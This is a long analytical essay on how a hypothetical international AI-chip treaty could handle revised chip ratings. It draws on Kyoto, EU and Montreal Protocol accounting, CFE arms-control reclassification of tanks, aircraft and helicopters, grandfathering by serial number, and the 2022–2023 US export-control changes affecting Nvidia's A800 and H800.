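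Later changes in method did not alter the assigned amount. Countries had to report their 1990 figures by the start of 2007, or a year after the protocol took effect for them if that was later. Under the accounting rules drafted in UNFCCC (2001), reviewers then examined the calculation and the secretariat recorded the result, which was then to "remain fixed for the commitment period". Emissions calculated from the latest statistics were therefore compared with an assigned amount based on statistics from about 2006.

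Suppose the country with 460 million tonnes emits 92 million a year for five years, which exactly meets its limit. Its statisticians then discover that they have been underestimating leaks from gas pipes, and the correction raises the estimates for all years by 5 per cent. The corrected figures are 105 million tonnes for 1990 and 96.6 million a year now, so the country has still cut its emissions by 8 per cent. But its five-year total is now 483 million tonnes, which is 23 million over its limit. If the correction had lowered every estimate by 5 per cent, the country would have had 23 million tonnes to spare, which it could have sold because the protocol allowed countries to trade parts of their assigned amounts.

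The rule also gave countries an incentive to find as many 1990 emissions as possible before the review and as few emissions as possible in later years after it. International reviewers were there to limit this, and there were still good reasons to fix the amount. Trading works badly if the number of units can change after someone has bought them, and a government planning a five-year budget needs to know its limit. Kyoto's designers accepted some inconsistency to get a fixed number. That is defensible when the errors are small compared with the cuts, but it meant that whether a country close to its limit complied was a matter of luck.

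### The EU restated its members' limits

The European Union did the opposite for its internal limits. From 2013 to 2020, each member state had an annual allocation for emissions outside the EU's carbon market, mainly from transport, buildings, farming and waste. The allocations led to a 2020 target, which governments had agreed as a percentage change from 2005. Commission Decision 2013/162/EU converted those percentages into tonnes twice, using the IPCC's older warming potentials in one annex and the newer ones in another, so the limits could switch to the newer values when the inventories did.

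The inventories changed again because countries adopted the IPCC's 2006 guidelines for estimating emissions. EU law provided for a check in 2016 of whether new methods had moved a member state's relevant emissions by more than 1 per cent, much lower than the 5 per cent threshold companies use. Decision 2017/1471 then restated the allocations for 2017 to 2020.

New accounting methods reduced Ireland's emissions allocation, even though its commitment to emit 20 per cent less than in 2005 hadn't changed. The allocation fell by about 1.1 million tonnes a year, from 46.9 million in 2013 to 43.5 million in 2016. At that rate it would have been 42.4 million in 2017 and about 39 million in 2020, but the restated allocations were about 40.9 million (3.5 per cent less) and 37.7 million. The new methods gave a lower estimate of 2005 emissions, so 80 per cent of that estimate was lower too. They also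 lowered the estimates of current emissions, so the smaller allocation wasn't necessarily harder to meet.

The Commission did not change the allocations for 2013 to 2016. Ireland could probably emit somewhat more in those years than consistent accounting would have allowed, but no country had to redo its accounts for a past year. The EU's limit under Kyoto covered the same eight years and came from a single calculation. EU Monitor gives it as 80 per cent of base-year emissions times eight, shared among the member states and Iceland.

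Restating the limits keeps the original promise by changing the number, which Kyoto's first period left fixed. The EU could do this partly because its members had already given the Commission the power to calculate the limits. The method also depends on having a percentage to recalculate from. If governments had simply bargained over tonnes, they would have had to bargain again to set an equivalent limit under the new methods.

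### Correcting a baseline under the Montreal Protocol

Sometimes the data are wrong even though the method is sound. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, sets many of its limits as a percentage of a country's past consumption. For most developing countries, the baseline for CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, was average consumption from 1995 to 1997. If customs officers missed some imports in those years, the baseline and every limit calculated from it were too low.

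Under Decision XIII/15, which the parties adopted in 2001, a country in that position has to submit its request to change the figure to the treaty's Implementation Committee. The committee checks the justification with the Ozone Secretariat and with the fund that pays for developing countries' phase-outs, then passes the request to the Meeting of the Parties for approval.

Decision XV/19 added a list of required evidence in 2003. A country that wants to change its baseline has to identify the years it believes are wrong and propose new figures. It must explain why the old figures are incorrect and the new ones correct, and describe how it collected and checked the data for both. It also has to provide supporting documents, such as invoices, shipping and customs papers from itself or its trading partners, and survey reports. Economic data and consumption trends can help the committee judge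 whether the new baseline is plausible. These rules cover only the quantities, and changing the ozone weights of the substances takes a separate decision by the parties.

The burden of proof is on the country that wants the change, which makes sense because a higher baseline gives it a higher limit. The same rule would make sense in a chip treaty that capped each country at a percentage of the stock it declared on the first day. A country that later said its opening inventory had missed 20,000 H100s would be asking for a higher cap, and the other parties should want to see invoices and serial numbers from before that day. Under a flat cap, as in the example of X and Y, declaring extra chips only uses up a country's headroom, so the danger is that it leaves them out.

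### From emissions to chips

Most of the triggers have a counterpart in a chip register. A purchase is like organic growth, a revision is like a new warming potential, and a correction is like the discovery of an error. Mergers are different. When Gamma buys a plant, it adds the plant's past emissions to its own base-year emissions. If Y bought a data centre's worth of chips from X, the world total would stay the same, as it does in a merger, but raising Y's cap to match would defeat the cap's purpose, which is to limit what each country has.

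A significance threshold would also need adapting for a treaty. Under company rules, each firm applies the threshold to its own accounts. If countries did the same, a B200 could have different ratings in different countries. In the last section's example, the revision changed X's total by 1.7 per cent and Y's by 10 per cent, so a 5 per cent threshold would leave X on the old ratings and put Y on the new ones. A treaty body would have to make one decision for all countries, and it should consider each country's headroom as well as the size of the change.

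Chips are easier to recount than emissions. Nobody can go back and measure what a factory emitted in 2005, but a register that lists each model and quantity allows an exact recount for any past date. Companies can legitimately decline to recalculate past emissions when the old data are missing, but that reason would seldom apply under a chip treaty with a good register.

The biggest difference is that emissions are a yearly flow and chips are a stock. A country starts each new Kyoto period with a count of zero, since its limit covers only what it emits from then on. Postponing a revision to the next period therefore works well, because the old emissions stay in the old accounts at the old warming potentials and no one has to convert them. The protocol's nearest equivalent to a stock is the unused allowance that a country may carry forward under Article 3.13. The article has no rule for converting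 this allowance if the warming potentials have changed.

A chip that a country bought in one period is still running in the next. If a chip treaty copied Article 5.3, Y could keep its 1.2 million Ascend 910Cs at the old rating until the period ended. When the next period began, Y would be 44,000 units over its cap, just as if the revision had applied at once, unless the parties had also changed the cap. The delay would give Y time to retire about 51,000 of the chips or to stop replacing the ones that fail.

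## How did the treaty on conventional forces in Europe reclassify equipment already in service?

Arms control treaties limit stocks, as a chip treaty would. A tank counts against the limit until its owner gets rid of it, not just in the accounting period when it was acquired. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) is a useful comparison because it had detailed procedures for changing the status of weapons that armies already owned. The 16 members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Warsaw Pact, including the Soviet Union, signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990.

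The treaty, which entered into force in November 1992, limited five categories of equipment between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Under the text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), each of the two groups of countries had 40 months from entry into force to get down to 20,000 battle tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured vehicles, 2,000 attack helicopters and 6,800 combat aircraft. The members of each group divided its totals among themselves. No country could have more than 13,300 tanks or 5,150 combat aircraft, about a third of the two groups' combined limits. According to NTI, a US non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, and the NATO members then suspended theirs.

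### Counting by name

The treaty counted each item as one toward the limit for its category, regardless of quality. An American M-60 and a Soviet T-72 each counted as one tank. The treaty therefore had no exchange rates between models, and the negotiators only had to decide which category, if any, a vehicle belonged to.

The negotiators first defined each category of equipment. A battle tank, for example, was a tracked armoured fighting vehicle that weighed at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and had a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could turn through a full circle. They then applied the definitions to equipment already in service and listed the types by name in a protocol.

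The US State Department explained these lists to the Senate in an article-by-article analysis of the treaty. Its section on them, *Article XXII*, describes a "type rule" under which every version of a listed type counted. The M-60 entry in the tank list also covered the M-60A1 and the M-60A3, which were not listed separately. An army could therefore replace its M-60A1s with M-60A3s without changing its total.

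When a new type or version entered service in the treaty area, its owner had to notify the other parties and send them technical data and photographs. Within 60 days, the parties had to begin work on updating the treaty's lists in the Joint Consultative Group, where every party had a seat and could block a decision. An update didn't count as an amendment to the treaty, so it didn't need approval from national parliaments.

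Each country was responsible only for its own technical data, and the others could accept the lists without accepting its figures. The parties could tolerate this because a tank's exact weight made no difference once the tank was on the list. Under a chip treaty, the figures would be used to calculate the rating. With the averaged rating from the example of X and Y, a 5 per cent error in the declared memory bandwidth of the Ascend 910C would change Y's total by nearly 29,000 units.

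The treaty allowed something close to a revision. The article-by-article analysis that accompanied The White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991) explains that the definition of a tank began with a general description of what tanks are for, which took precedence over the technical figures. If a country fielded a vehicle that did a tank's job with a gun smaller than 75 millimetres, the Joint Consultative Group could change the figures to include it. A vehicle already in service would then start to count even though nobody had altered it. This was a hypothetical case, and the country that owned the vehicle would have had to agree to the change.

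Italy was still developing the Centauro, an armoured vehicle with wheels instead of tracks, when the parties agreed that it would count as a tank once it entered service. They also wrote wheeled vehicles into the definition of a tank. Italy could then decide how many to buy knowing that each would count against its tank limit. A chip treaty could likewise rate new models before anyone installs them, although an early rating can still go out of date.

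### Look-alikes

Armies often build command vehicles and artillery tractors on the same chassis as armoured personnel carriers. They can be hard to tell apart from outside, so the treaty created a class of "look-alikes". A look-alike had the same chassis as a carrier and a similar exterior, but no gun of 20 millimetres or more and no room inside for an infantry squad. It didn't count against the limits, but its owner still had to report it, open it to inspection and supply a photograph of the interior showing why it couldn't carry a squad.

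To be exempt, a vehicle also had to be on the look-alike list by name. The BTR-40 CP, a version of the Soviet BTR-40 carrier, was on the list, so it didn't count toward the treaty's limits. Every other version counted, even if it was just as useless for carrying troops. This was harsh on owners of unlisted versions, but it spared inspectors from judging each vehicle individually.

The hardest case was the MT-LB, a Soviet armoured vehicle that could carry troops but that the Soviet army mostly used to tow anti-tank guns. The Soviet Union wanted it left out of the treaty. Under the compromise, an MT-LB counted as a personnel carrier unless its owner removed the squad's seats on the left side and welded ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. Owners had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to make these changes.

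The Soviet Union reported that it had 10,200 MT-LBs when it signed the treaty, of which only 1,300 were still unmodified. The other 8,900 didn't count, an exemption equal to about 45 per cent of the 20,000 armoured vehicles that any one country could have. *Article XXII* defends the exemption by arguing that the racks removed the troop-carrying capacity as effectively as the changes made to many NATO look-alikes. The State Department was trying to get the treaty through the Senate, so it had reason to take a generous view.

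### How a combat trainer stopped counting

Air forces train pilots in two-seat versions of single-seat combat aircraft. Many of these trainers can carry weapons, so they counted as combat aircraft. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reclassification of Specific Models or Versions* let countries take some of them out of the count.

Seven trainer models qualified for reclassification: the MiG-15U, MiG-21U, MiG-23U, MiG-25U, Su-15U, Su-17U and UIL-28. All were Soviet designs, and the parties could not add to the list later. NATO countries chose not to put forward their own trainers because these were two-seat versions of modern aircraft such as the F-16, which were too valuable in combat to disarm.

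The procedure went as follows.

1. By the treaty's entry into force, a country told the others how many aircraft of each model it planned to reclassify. It gave separate figures for aircraft that it would have to disarm and for aircraft that had none of the listed components and needed only certification.
2. At least 42 days before disarming the first aircraft of a model, it sent the others a diagram of the weapon systems, a description of the work, and photographs of each component in place and of the same spot after its removal.
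3. It removed the fittings for attaching weapons, the controls for selecting and firing them, and any aiming or guidance equipment that wasn't part of the navigation and flight controls. Electronic warfare and reconnaissance equipment had to go too, with its antennas. Mechanics also had to take out the wiring or, where that wasn't practical, cut sections out of it. If an attachment point was part of the airframe, they had to make it unusable.
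4. It notified the others of the certification, and they could send inspectors. The inspectors had no right to watch the disarming itself, but they could check the result. The country could not refuse them, and these visits did not use up the treaty's inspection quotas.
5. Within seven days of finishing, it sent the others the serial numbers of the certified aircraft and the units or locations they would go to.
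6. If no party raised an "ambiguity" within 30 days of receiving that notice, the reclassification was complete.

A trainer counted in full toward the limit until it was certified as unarmed, even if its weapon controls had already been removed. Suppose a country with a limit of 5,150 combat aircraft had 5,300, including 200 MiG-21U trainers. To meet its limit through this protocol, it had to have 150 of the trainers certified by the deadline. Merely starting work on all 200 would not lower its count. Delay therefore hurt the country that wanted the lower count, which was also the country best able to speed up the work.

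The treaty also allowed each country to reclassify no more than 550 aircraft in total, of which no more than 130 could be MiG-25Us, and required it to finish within 40 months of the treaty's entry into force. For a country at the 5,150 limit, 550 aircraft was about 11 per cent extra. The negotiators therefore knew in advance how much it could matter if reclassification turned out to be easier to reverse than they hoped.

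The last step was the weak point because one party could delay or even prevent a reclassification by raising an ambiguity and never agreeing that it was resolved, as *Article XXII* acknowledges. The owner could take the dispute to the Joint Consultative Group, but that body decided by consensus, so the objecting party could block a decision there too.

### Helicopters

The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Categorisation of Combat Helicopters* classified combat helicopters by their use of guided weapons. Specialised attack helicopters, designed mainly to fire guided weapons, always counted towards the treaty's limits. Multi-purpose attack helicopters, which could fire them but also did other jobs, counted too unless their owner converted them into combat support helicopters by removing the attachments for guided weapons and the associated aiming systems. Certification, inspection and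 the 30-day wait worked as they did for trainers, but the protocol set no ceiling on the number of conversions.

A converted helicopter could still be armed. The State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the protocol notes that combat support helicopters could carry weapons for self-defence and for use against ground targets over an area. The parties had chosen to limit one capability and were willing to allow the rest.

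Some types, such as the Soviet Mi-8 and the British Wessex, were on both the attack list and the support list, because armies flew them with and without guided weapons. A country that had both versions of a type had to declare each helicopter with any of the guided-weapon features as an attack helicopter, and could declare the others as support helicopters. Inspectors could look inside the helicopters to check.

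The Mi-24 was a specialised attack helicopter, so every version should have counted towards the treaty's limits. But the protocol let the Soviet Union exclude up to 100 Mi-24Rs and Mi-24Ks as a "unique exception". These versions were equipped for reconnaissance, spotting targets, or taking chemical, biological and radiological samples. Any beyond 100 counted as attack helicopters, however they were equipped. Because the parties had negotiated a quota instead of setting a technical test, two identical Mi-24Rs could have a different status if only one was within the quota. The exempt helicopters remained open to inspection.

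### The tanks that joined the navy

On the day they signed the treaty, the parties exchanged figures on their forces. The Soviet Union left more than 6,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and pieces of artillery out of its figures. According to the State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by the Governments*, these belonged to organisations such as the naval infantry, coastal defence, the Strategic Rocket Forces and civil defence. In February 1991 the Soviet Union corrected its figures and accepted that some of the items counted under the treaty, but it still left out almost 5,500.

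Moscow claimed that the counting rules didn't apply to weapons in these organisations. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the dispute was mainly about three army divisions, which the Soviet Union had transferred to these forces with their weapons. If the claim had succeeded, moving a tank to naval command could have removed it from the count.

The treaty's text gave this claim little support. Article III applied the limits to all equipment in the five categories within the treaty area, with listed exceptions such as equipment in museums, in transit or awaiting export, and some equipment of internal security forces. Naval equipment was not among them. When the parties wanted special treatment for naval forces, they put it in writing. *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991) describes a separate declaration on land-based naval aircraft, which limited each alliance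 to 430 and any one country to 400.

The other 21 signatories rejected the Soviet position. In February the US government said that it would not send the treaty to Congress until the Soviet Union complied. The British government told Parliament in March that it did not accept the claim (Hansard, 1991). The Soviet General Staff strongly opposed counting the weapons. In May its chief, General Moiseyev, went to Washington with orders from President Gorbachev "not to come home without this problem being resolved", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*.

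The settlement came at a special conference in Vienna on 14 June 1991. The figures below are the maximum holdings given in the Soviet government's *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991). They match the holdings it had declared for the day it signed the treaty.

| Force | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 | Capped, with equal cuts |
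| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | Capped, with equal cuts |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | – | 1,701 | – | Capped, outside the treaty limits |

The Soviet naval infantry and coastal defence forces could keep their equipment. In return, the Soviet Union would make extra cuts of the same size: 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery. Its maximum of 13,150 tanks would include the tanks in these two forces, so if they kept all 933, the rest of its forces could have 12,217. The Strategic Rocket Forces kept their vehicles outside the limits under the exception for internal security, provided they had only personnel carriers.

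Some of the cuts were less demanding than the totals suggest. Of the 1,725 armoured vehicles, 753 were MT-LBs that would get the ammunition racks and become look-alikes. The Soviet Union also had to destroy or convert only half of the 933 tanks, rounded up to 467, inside the treaty area. It could move the rest east of the Urals and destroy an equal number of tanks there, where satellites could observe the destruction but no inspectors would be present.

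Neither side had to admit that it had been wrong about the treaty. The statement was legally binding but formally separate from the treaty, and it referred to weapons "in the Treaty-limited categories" to avoid saying whether the treaty limited them. From then on, unless the texts provided otherwise, all such equipment based on land in the treaty area would count "irrespective of assignment". In July, a second entry in Hansard (1991) recorded the British government's view that the Soviet Union would "in practice comply with the limits".

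A chip treaty would need a similar rule from the start, because a revision gives countries a new reason to reassign chips. After the revision in the example, Y is 44,000 units over its cap. If chips in Y's navy didn't count, Y could get back under the cap by transferring about 51,000 Ascend 910Cs to naval command, even if the chips stayed in the same racks and ran the same jobs.

The Soviet Union had also reduced its total by moving equipment out of the treaty area before it signed. A table in *Over my dead body!*, a chapter from a history of the treaty's inspections, shows the number of Soviet tanks west of the Urals falling from 41,580 in July 1988 to 20,694 at signature. There were several reasons for this, including withdrawals that Moscow had promised its neighbours, but *The CFE Treaty*, a US Senate report, adds that the Soviet military also wanted to avoid destroying the equipment.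 The move was legal. In a second statement, *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the Soviet government promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks east of the Urals by 1995, along with other equipment. Chips are much easier to ship than tanks, and their owner can keep using them remotely after moving them abroad, so a chip treaty should cover chips that a party controls in other countries.

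### Which chips could change status this way?

Apart from the Mi-24 quota, CFE's procedures for removing a weapon from the count depended on whether that particular weapon had been altered or had never had the relevant parts. An inspector could check this by examining the weapon. Some changes to chips would fit this model.

Under Epoch AI's inference index, a chip's rating depends partly on how many others it is connected to. If a treaty used such a rating, an owner might break up large groups of chips to lower its counted total. The parties could treat this like a helicopter conversion and count the chips at the higher rating until inspectors had certified the new layout. The same rule could apply to a chip whose owner had permanently throttled it. However, reconnecting a rack is probably easier than rewiring a fighter, so inspectors would need to come back, as they could under CFE, which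 let them look inside a certified trainer on later visits.

Certifying hardware without altering it could also be useful. If a treaty covers hardware that someone could repurpose for AI, as the Scher draft may, an owner of graphics cards could try to show that they lack the memory or fast links that AI work requires. This is weaker proof than a missing missile rail, because better software might make the same cards useful for AI a few years later. The certificate should therefore have an expiry date.

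Reclassifying chips would involve much larger numbers than CFE did. Under CFE, a country that reclassified all 550 trainers in 40 months had to certify about 14 a month. If Y permanently disabled 51,000 Ascends over the same period to get back under its cap, it would need about 1,300 certifications a month. But Huawei's largest systems connect 384 of these chips, so 51,000 chips would fill only about 133 systems. If inspectors could certify a whole system at a time, they would need to certify three or four a month.

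Y's original problem doesn't fit the model at all. The parties have changed their view of how much memory bandwidth matters, but Y's chips are the same as they were before the revision. Y can't remove the bandwidth, because the memory sits next to the processor in the same package and the chip is useless without it. Y could disable or scrap chips, but it can't make a modest alteration or show an inspector that a part has been removed.

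If the CFE parties had decided in 1995 that towing anti-tank guns was as dangerous as carrying troops, all 8,900 modified MT-LBs would have come into the count at once, with their racks still welded in and their seats still missing. Something similar happens to Nvidia's H20 when a memory test is added to the speed test for covered clusters, because every H20 then counts for more although nobody has altered it. CFE had no procedure for bringing a whole class of old equipment into the count against its owner's wishes. It therefore provides good evidence on how to verify that a weapon has changed, but almost none on what countries will accept when only the rating has changed.

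A chip treaty could try to avoid revised ratings by counting every chip as one unit, as CFE did with tanks. X could then replace its 200,000 H100s with 200,000 B200s without changing its total, although the original speed rating would count the new chips as 456,000 H100-equivalents. The CFE negotiators could accept the difference between an M-60 tank and a T-72, but the difference between an H100 and a GB300 is too large to ignore in a limit on computing power, whichever measure the parties use.

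A compromise would be to sort chips into a few broad classes, each with its own limit, as CFE did with tanks and artillery. Small changes to the rating method would then usually leave a chip in its class, and Y's 10 per cent might not matter. But if a revision moved a model into a higher class, every chip of that model would move with it, and the owner could have a million chips in a class where it had no room for them.

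## Can chips already installed keep their old rating?

Y's government would probably begin by asking the other parties to let its existing chips keep their old rating, which is the simplest form of grandfathering. Its 1.2 million Ascend 910Cs would still count at 0.79 units each, and only chips it installed after the revision would count at the new 0.87. Y would stay at 948,000 units, with 52,000 free. Its position a few years later would depend on whether the old rating belongs to a particular chip, a model or an owner, and on whether the parties let it expire.

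### Who or what has the old rating

The last column of the table assumes that Y replaces each worn-out 910C with a new one.

| What keeps the old rating | When it loses it | What inspectors have to establish | Y's total after replacing every chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each chip on a list of serial numbers | When its owner retires it | Whether this particular chip is on the list | 1,044,000 |
| Each chip on the list, with conditions | When its owner retires, moves or sells it | The same, plus where the chip is and who owns it | 1,044,000 |
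| Every chip installed before the revision, for a fixed term | On an agreed date | Which chips predate the revision, until that date | 1,044,000 |
| Every chip of an existing model | Never | How many chips of that model there are | 948,000 |
| An agreed number of one owner's chips | Never | How many chips there are and whose they are | 948,000 |

Grandfathering by model is the easiest to inspect, because inspectors don't need to know when Huawei made a given 910C. But then the revision would never apply to the 910C. Y could keep replacing its whole stock at the old rating of 0.79 and use its free units to add about 66,000 more. Huawei would also have a reason to keep using the name for new chips. The treaty on conventional forces counted every version of a listed tank as the same type, and if a chip treaty did the same, a later 910C with twice the memory would get the old rating. To prevent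 that, the parties would have to tie the exemption to a fixed specification.

A quota for each owner would resemble the exception for 100 Soviet Mi-24 helicopters. Y could have 1.2 million 910Cs at the old rating, and it wouldn't matter which ones. This can work if the owner is a country. If the quotas belong to companies, inspectors have to find out who really owns the chips, and companies that want to evade export controls often hide behind shell companies.

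The conditions on moving and selling matter because an old rating has value. After the revision, X has 101,000 units free, enough for about 116,000 new 910Cs. If chips kept their old rating when sold, X could use those units for about 128,000 of Y's used 910Cs instead. A used chip would then be worth more than a new one to any buyer close to its cap, and chips with old ratings would tend to end up with the parties that had the fewest free units. Ending the old rating on sale prevents this. Ending it when the chip moves is harder to justify, unless the parties worry that the chip is harder to inspect in its new location.

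If installed chips keep their old rating for a fixed term, the inspectors' extra work ends on a known date, but Y's total jumps on that date. Suppose the term is two years and Y replaces a fifth of its chips each year. By the end of the term, Y has replaced 480,000 chips and its total is 986,400. The remaining 720,000 chips then switch to the new rating overnight, which raises the total to 1,044,000.

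### Telling two identical chips apart

Grandfathering chips by serial number gives inspectors an unusual task. Two 910Cs in the same rack may have the same design and run the same software, yet one counts for 0.79 and the other for 0.87 only because their histories differ.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks for US export controls that would also suit a treaty. Before an on-site inspection, the company hands over an inventory with serial numbers and a map of its racks. The inspectors then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against the inventory. This requires a current inventory, which US regulators mostly don't have. Their licence applications and export filings record how many chips companies have shipped over the years, but not how many are still in place. Only data centres in a special programme for approved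 buyers have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

A treaty register would solve that problem if it included every serial number. The Scher draft calls for them only where available. The parties would also have to close the list before anyone could benefit from adding to it. If they drew it up after adopting the revision, Y could add chips it had bought the week before.

Serial numbers can be faked. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. They say non-working replicas with serial-number stickers stood in for the missing servers during inspections. Inspectors can catch a dummy by checking that it runs. But a country that cheated on grandfathering would need to put an old chip's number on a working new chip, which would pass that check.

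Attestation would help here, because many advanced chips contain a unique cryptographic key that can prove their identity, and relabeling a chip doesn't change its key. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number, then confirming their identity by attestation while they are powered up. They also propose random return requests, which would give an owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship a particular chip to a nearby office for examination. If the old rating ends when a chip moves, trusted servers at known locations can measure how quickly the chip responds to a signal, which gives an upper limit on its distance from them. Engineers have built a rudimentary version of this location check for the H100. Inspectors in Y would need Huawei's chips to support something equivalent.

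Each false label would hide so little that Y would have to mislabel a huge number of chips. Suppose Y has replaced its whole stock and wants to stay under the cap by declaring new chips as old. It has to hide 44,000 units, and each false label hides 0.08, so it needs 550,000 false labels. Every chip it declares as old would then be mislabelled, so one proper test would expose it. A year earlier, when Y still had 240,000 genuine old chips, 310,000 of the 550,000 chips it declared as old would be mislabelled, and inspectors who tested five at random would have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

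False labels are much harder to find when a revision changes a rating by a lot, because each one hides more. Under the memory test in the Scher paper, an H20's rating rises from 0.15 H100s to 1.2, so each false label would hide 1.05 units. About 42,000 false labels in a stock of a million chips would then hide 44,000 units. Still, grandfathering is easier to verify than most treaty terms because it only requires reliably identifying each chip. Ansari concludes that the hardware checks a treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters that count operations, are also the least mature.

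### Y reaches its cap anyway

Under the serial-number version, each new 910C that replaces an old one adds 0.08 units to Y's total. After $n$ replacements, Y holds

$$H(n) = 948{,}000 + 0.08\,n$$

This reaches the cap of 1,000,000 when $n$ is 650,000. If chips last five years and Y bought them at a steady pace, Y replaces 240,000 a year and reaches the cap after 2.7 years, so grandfathering only delays the overrun.

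After that, Y can keep replacing chips, but each old 910C it retires frees 0.79 units and each new one takes up 0.87, so it can install only about 91 new chips for every 100 it retires. By the time the last old chip is gone, Y has about 1,149,000 chips, 51,000 fewer than it started with. Applying the new rating to every chip on the first day would have required the same reduction, but here Y never has to switch off a working chip. Instead, it leaves some worn-out chips unreplaced between about two and a half and five years after the revision.

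The result is sensitive to the assumed five-year life. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) found that recent generations of chips had stayed in use for training the most advanced models for about four years. Y would reach its cap after 2.2 years if it replaced its chips every four years, and after 4.3 years if it replaced them every eight.

Physical wear alone would bring Y to its cap slowly. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at a US supercomputing centre, where operators had to replace about 0.45 per cent of the chips each year. At that rate Y would replace 5,400 chips a year and take 120 years to reach its cap. Even with ten times as many failures, it would take 12 years. So when Y reaches the cap depends mostly on when it decides its old chips are no longer worth running, and the old rating gives it a reason to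 put that off.

Y probably wouldn't keep buying 910Cs for five years, since newer chips would come out. If it switched to chips with a balance of speed and memory closer to the H100's, it might never reach the cap. Matching the 16-bit speed of its current stock would take about 416,000 B200s, which would count as about 969,000 units under the new rating, still below the cap. Y might not find anyone willing to sell them, though. The main benefit of grandfathering for Y may therefore be the chance to change what it buys.

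### Is it fair, and does it leave too much uncounted?

Y's best argument is that it relied on the old rating. If the parties can later recount purchases that were within the rules when they were made, no government can be sure that a data centre it approves today will still be lawful in three years. The Kyoto Protocol protected governments from this by applying new warming potentials only to later commitment periods.

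The other parties can reply that Y signed a treaty that provides for revisions, so it relied on a number it knew could change, like an investor who builds on land with a flood map due for review. That reply is fair for chips Y bought after someone proposed the change, but much weaker for those it bought years earlier, when nobody was talking about memory.

Letting installed chips keep their old rating also gives governments less reason to fight a revision. Making Y switch off 51,000 working chips would destroy something valuable, and its government would fight a revision that required this. A treaty body that can't pass revisions without a fight may end up with ratings that are years out of date, which would be worse than a good rating that applies only to new chips.

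X would see the bargain differently, because on the day of the revision Y has 1,044,000 units by the measure the parties now consider correct, but only 948,000 count toward the cap. The uncounted 96,000 units are almost a tenth of the cap. This gap will close as Y replaces its chips, but if the parties adopted the revision because memory makes a military or safety difference, the memory in Y's installed chips already makes that difference.

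This objection has some force because old chips stay useful for a long time. The Institute for Progress reported in December 2025 that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters of AI chips mainly used Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, launched in 2022, and the H200. In June 2025, xAI's Colossus data centre had 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 of the newer GB200s, and the older chips supplied over 70 per cent of its computing power. If the parties had revised their ratings that month and exempted everything already installed, the new ratings would at first have applied to almost nothing. Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year, so older chips may lose their importance sooner in future.

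Grandfathering also treats latecomers worse. Suppose a third country, Z, wants to buy the same 1.2 million Ascends the year after the revision. Under the new rating they would count as 1,044,000 units, so the treaty would bar Z from buying them even though Y is already running the same stock. Y can say that its advantage is temporary, which is true if chips are grandfathered by serial number. Grandfathering by model would treat Y and Z alike, but only by exempting the 910C from the new rating forever.

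A rule that lets installed chips keep their old rating rewards anyone who buys before a revision. If Y hears that one is coming, it can use its remaining 52,000 units to buy about 66,000 more 910Cs at the old rating. Its stock would then be worth about 1,101,000 units at the new rating, 10 per cent over the cap instead of 4 per cent. The effect would be much larger with H20s. A country with 52,000 units free could buy about 347,000 H20s at 0.15 units each, and under the memory test they would be worth 416,000 units.

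The parties can prevent most of this with an early cut-off date, such as protecting only chips that were in the register on the day someone formally proposed the revision. A country that bought chips after that date would bear the risk itself. However, a party could then unsettle a rival's purchases just by making a proposal, and rumours would start before the formal proposal. But a cut-off at the date of adoption, or worse, at the date the revision takes effect, would give countries a strong reason to rush their purchases.

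Finally, a country may keep old chips running longer than it otherwise would. Y has little incentive to do this, because a new 910C uses only 10 per cent more of Y's allowance than an old one, and a better or more efficient chip would easily make up for that. But the owner of an exempt H20 would need eight times as much allowance to replace it with an identical chip, and so would be reluctant ever to switch the old one off.

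Whether installed chips should keep their old rating depends more on the size of the change than on principle. For a revision like Y's, which changes ratings by a tenth, grandfathering by serial number seems worthwhile because the uncounted amount is modest and shrinks on its own, and cheating is hard to hide. For a revision that multiplies a chip's rating by eight, the same rule would leave most of what worried the parties uncounted.

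### The A800 and the H800

The nearest real case is the change in US export controls between 2022 and 2023. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The new category covered chips that had both a processing speed of 4,800 or more on an early version of TPP and, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips.

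Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. The company responded with two versions for China, the A800 and the H800, which kept the originals' 16-bit arithmetic speed but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, at 400 gigabytes per second. That was too slow to meet the second condition, so Nvidia could sell both versions without a licence. Morningstar's *Nvidia*, an analyst's note from the following year, describes them as "lower-performing but permissible versions".

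A year later the bureau changed the test. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it had learned that chips outside the 2022 rule could train AI models nearly as well as those the rule covered. The revised thresholds covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, however slow its links. A new performance-density test also covered some chips with a TPP as low as 1,600, to stop buyers from getting around the rule with many small chips. (The bureau said in one reply to public comments that it had kept the transfer-rate condition, but the new thresholds omit it.) The A800, with a TPP of 4,992, was now slightly above the 4,800 threshold, and the H800, at 15,824, was far above it. Nvidia (2023) listed both as affected in a filing to investors on the day the bureau released the rule.

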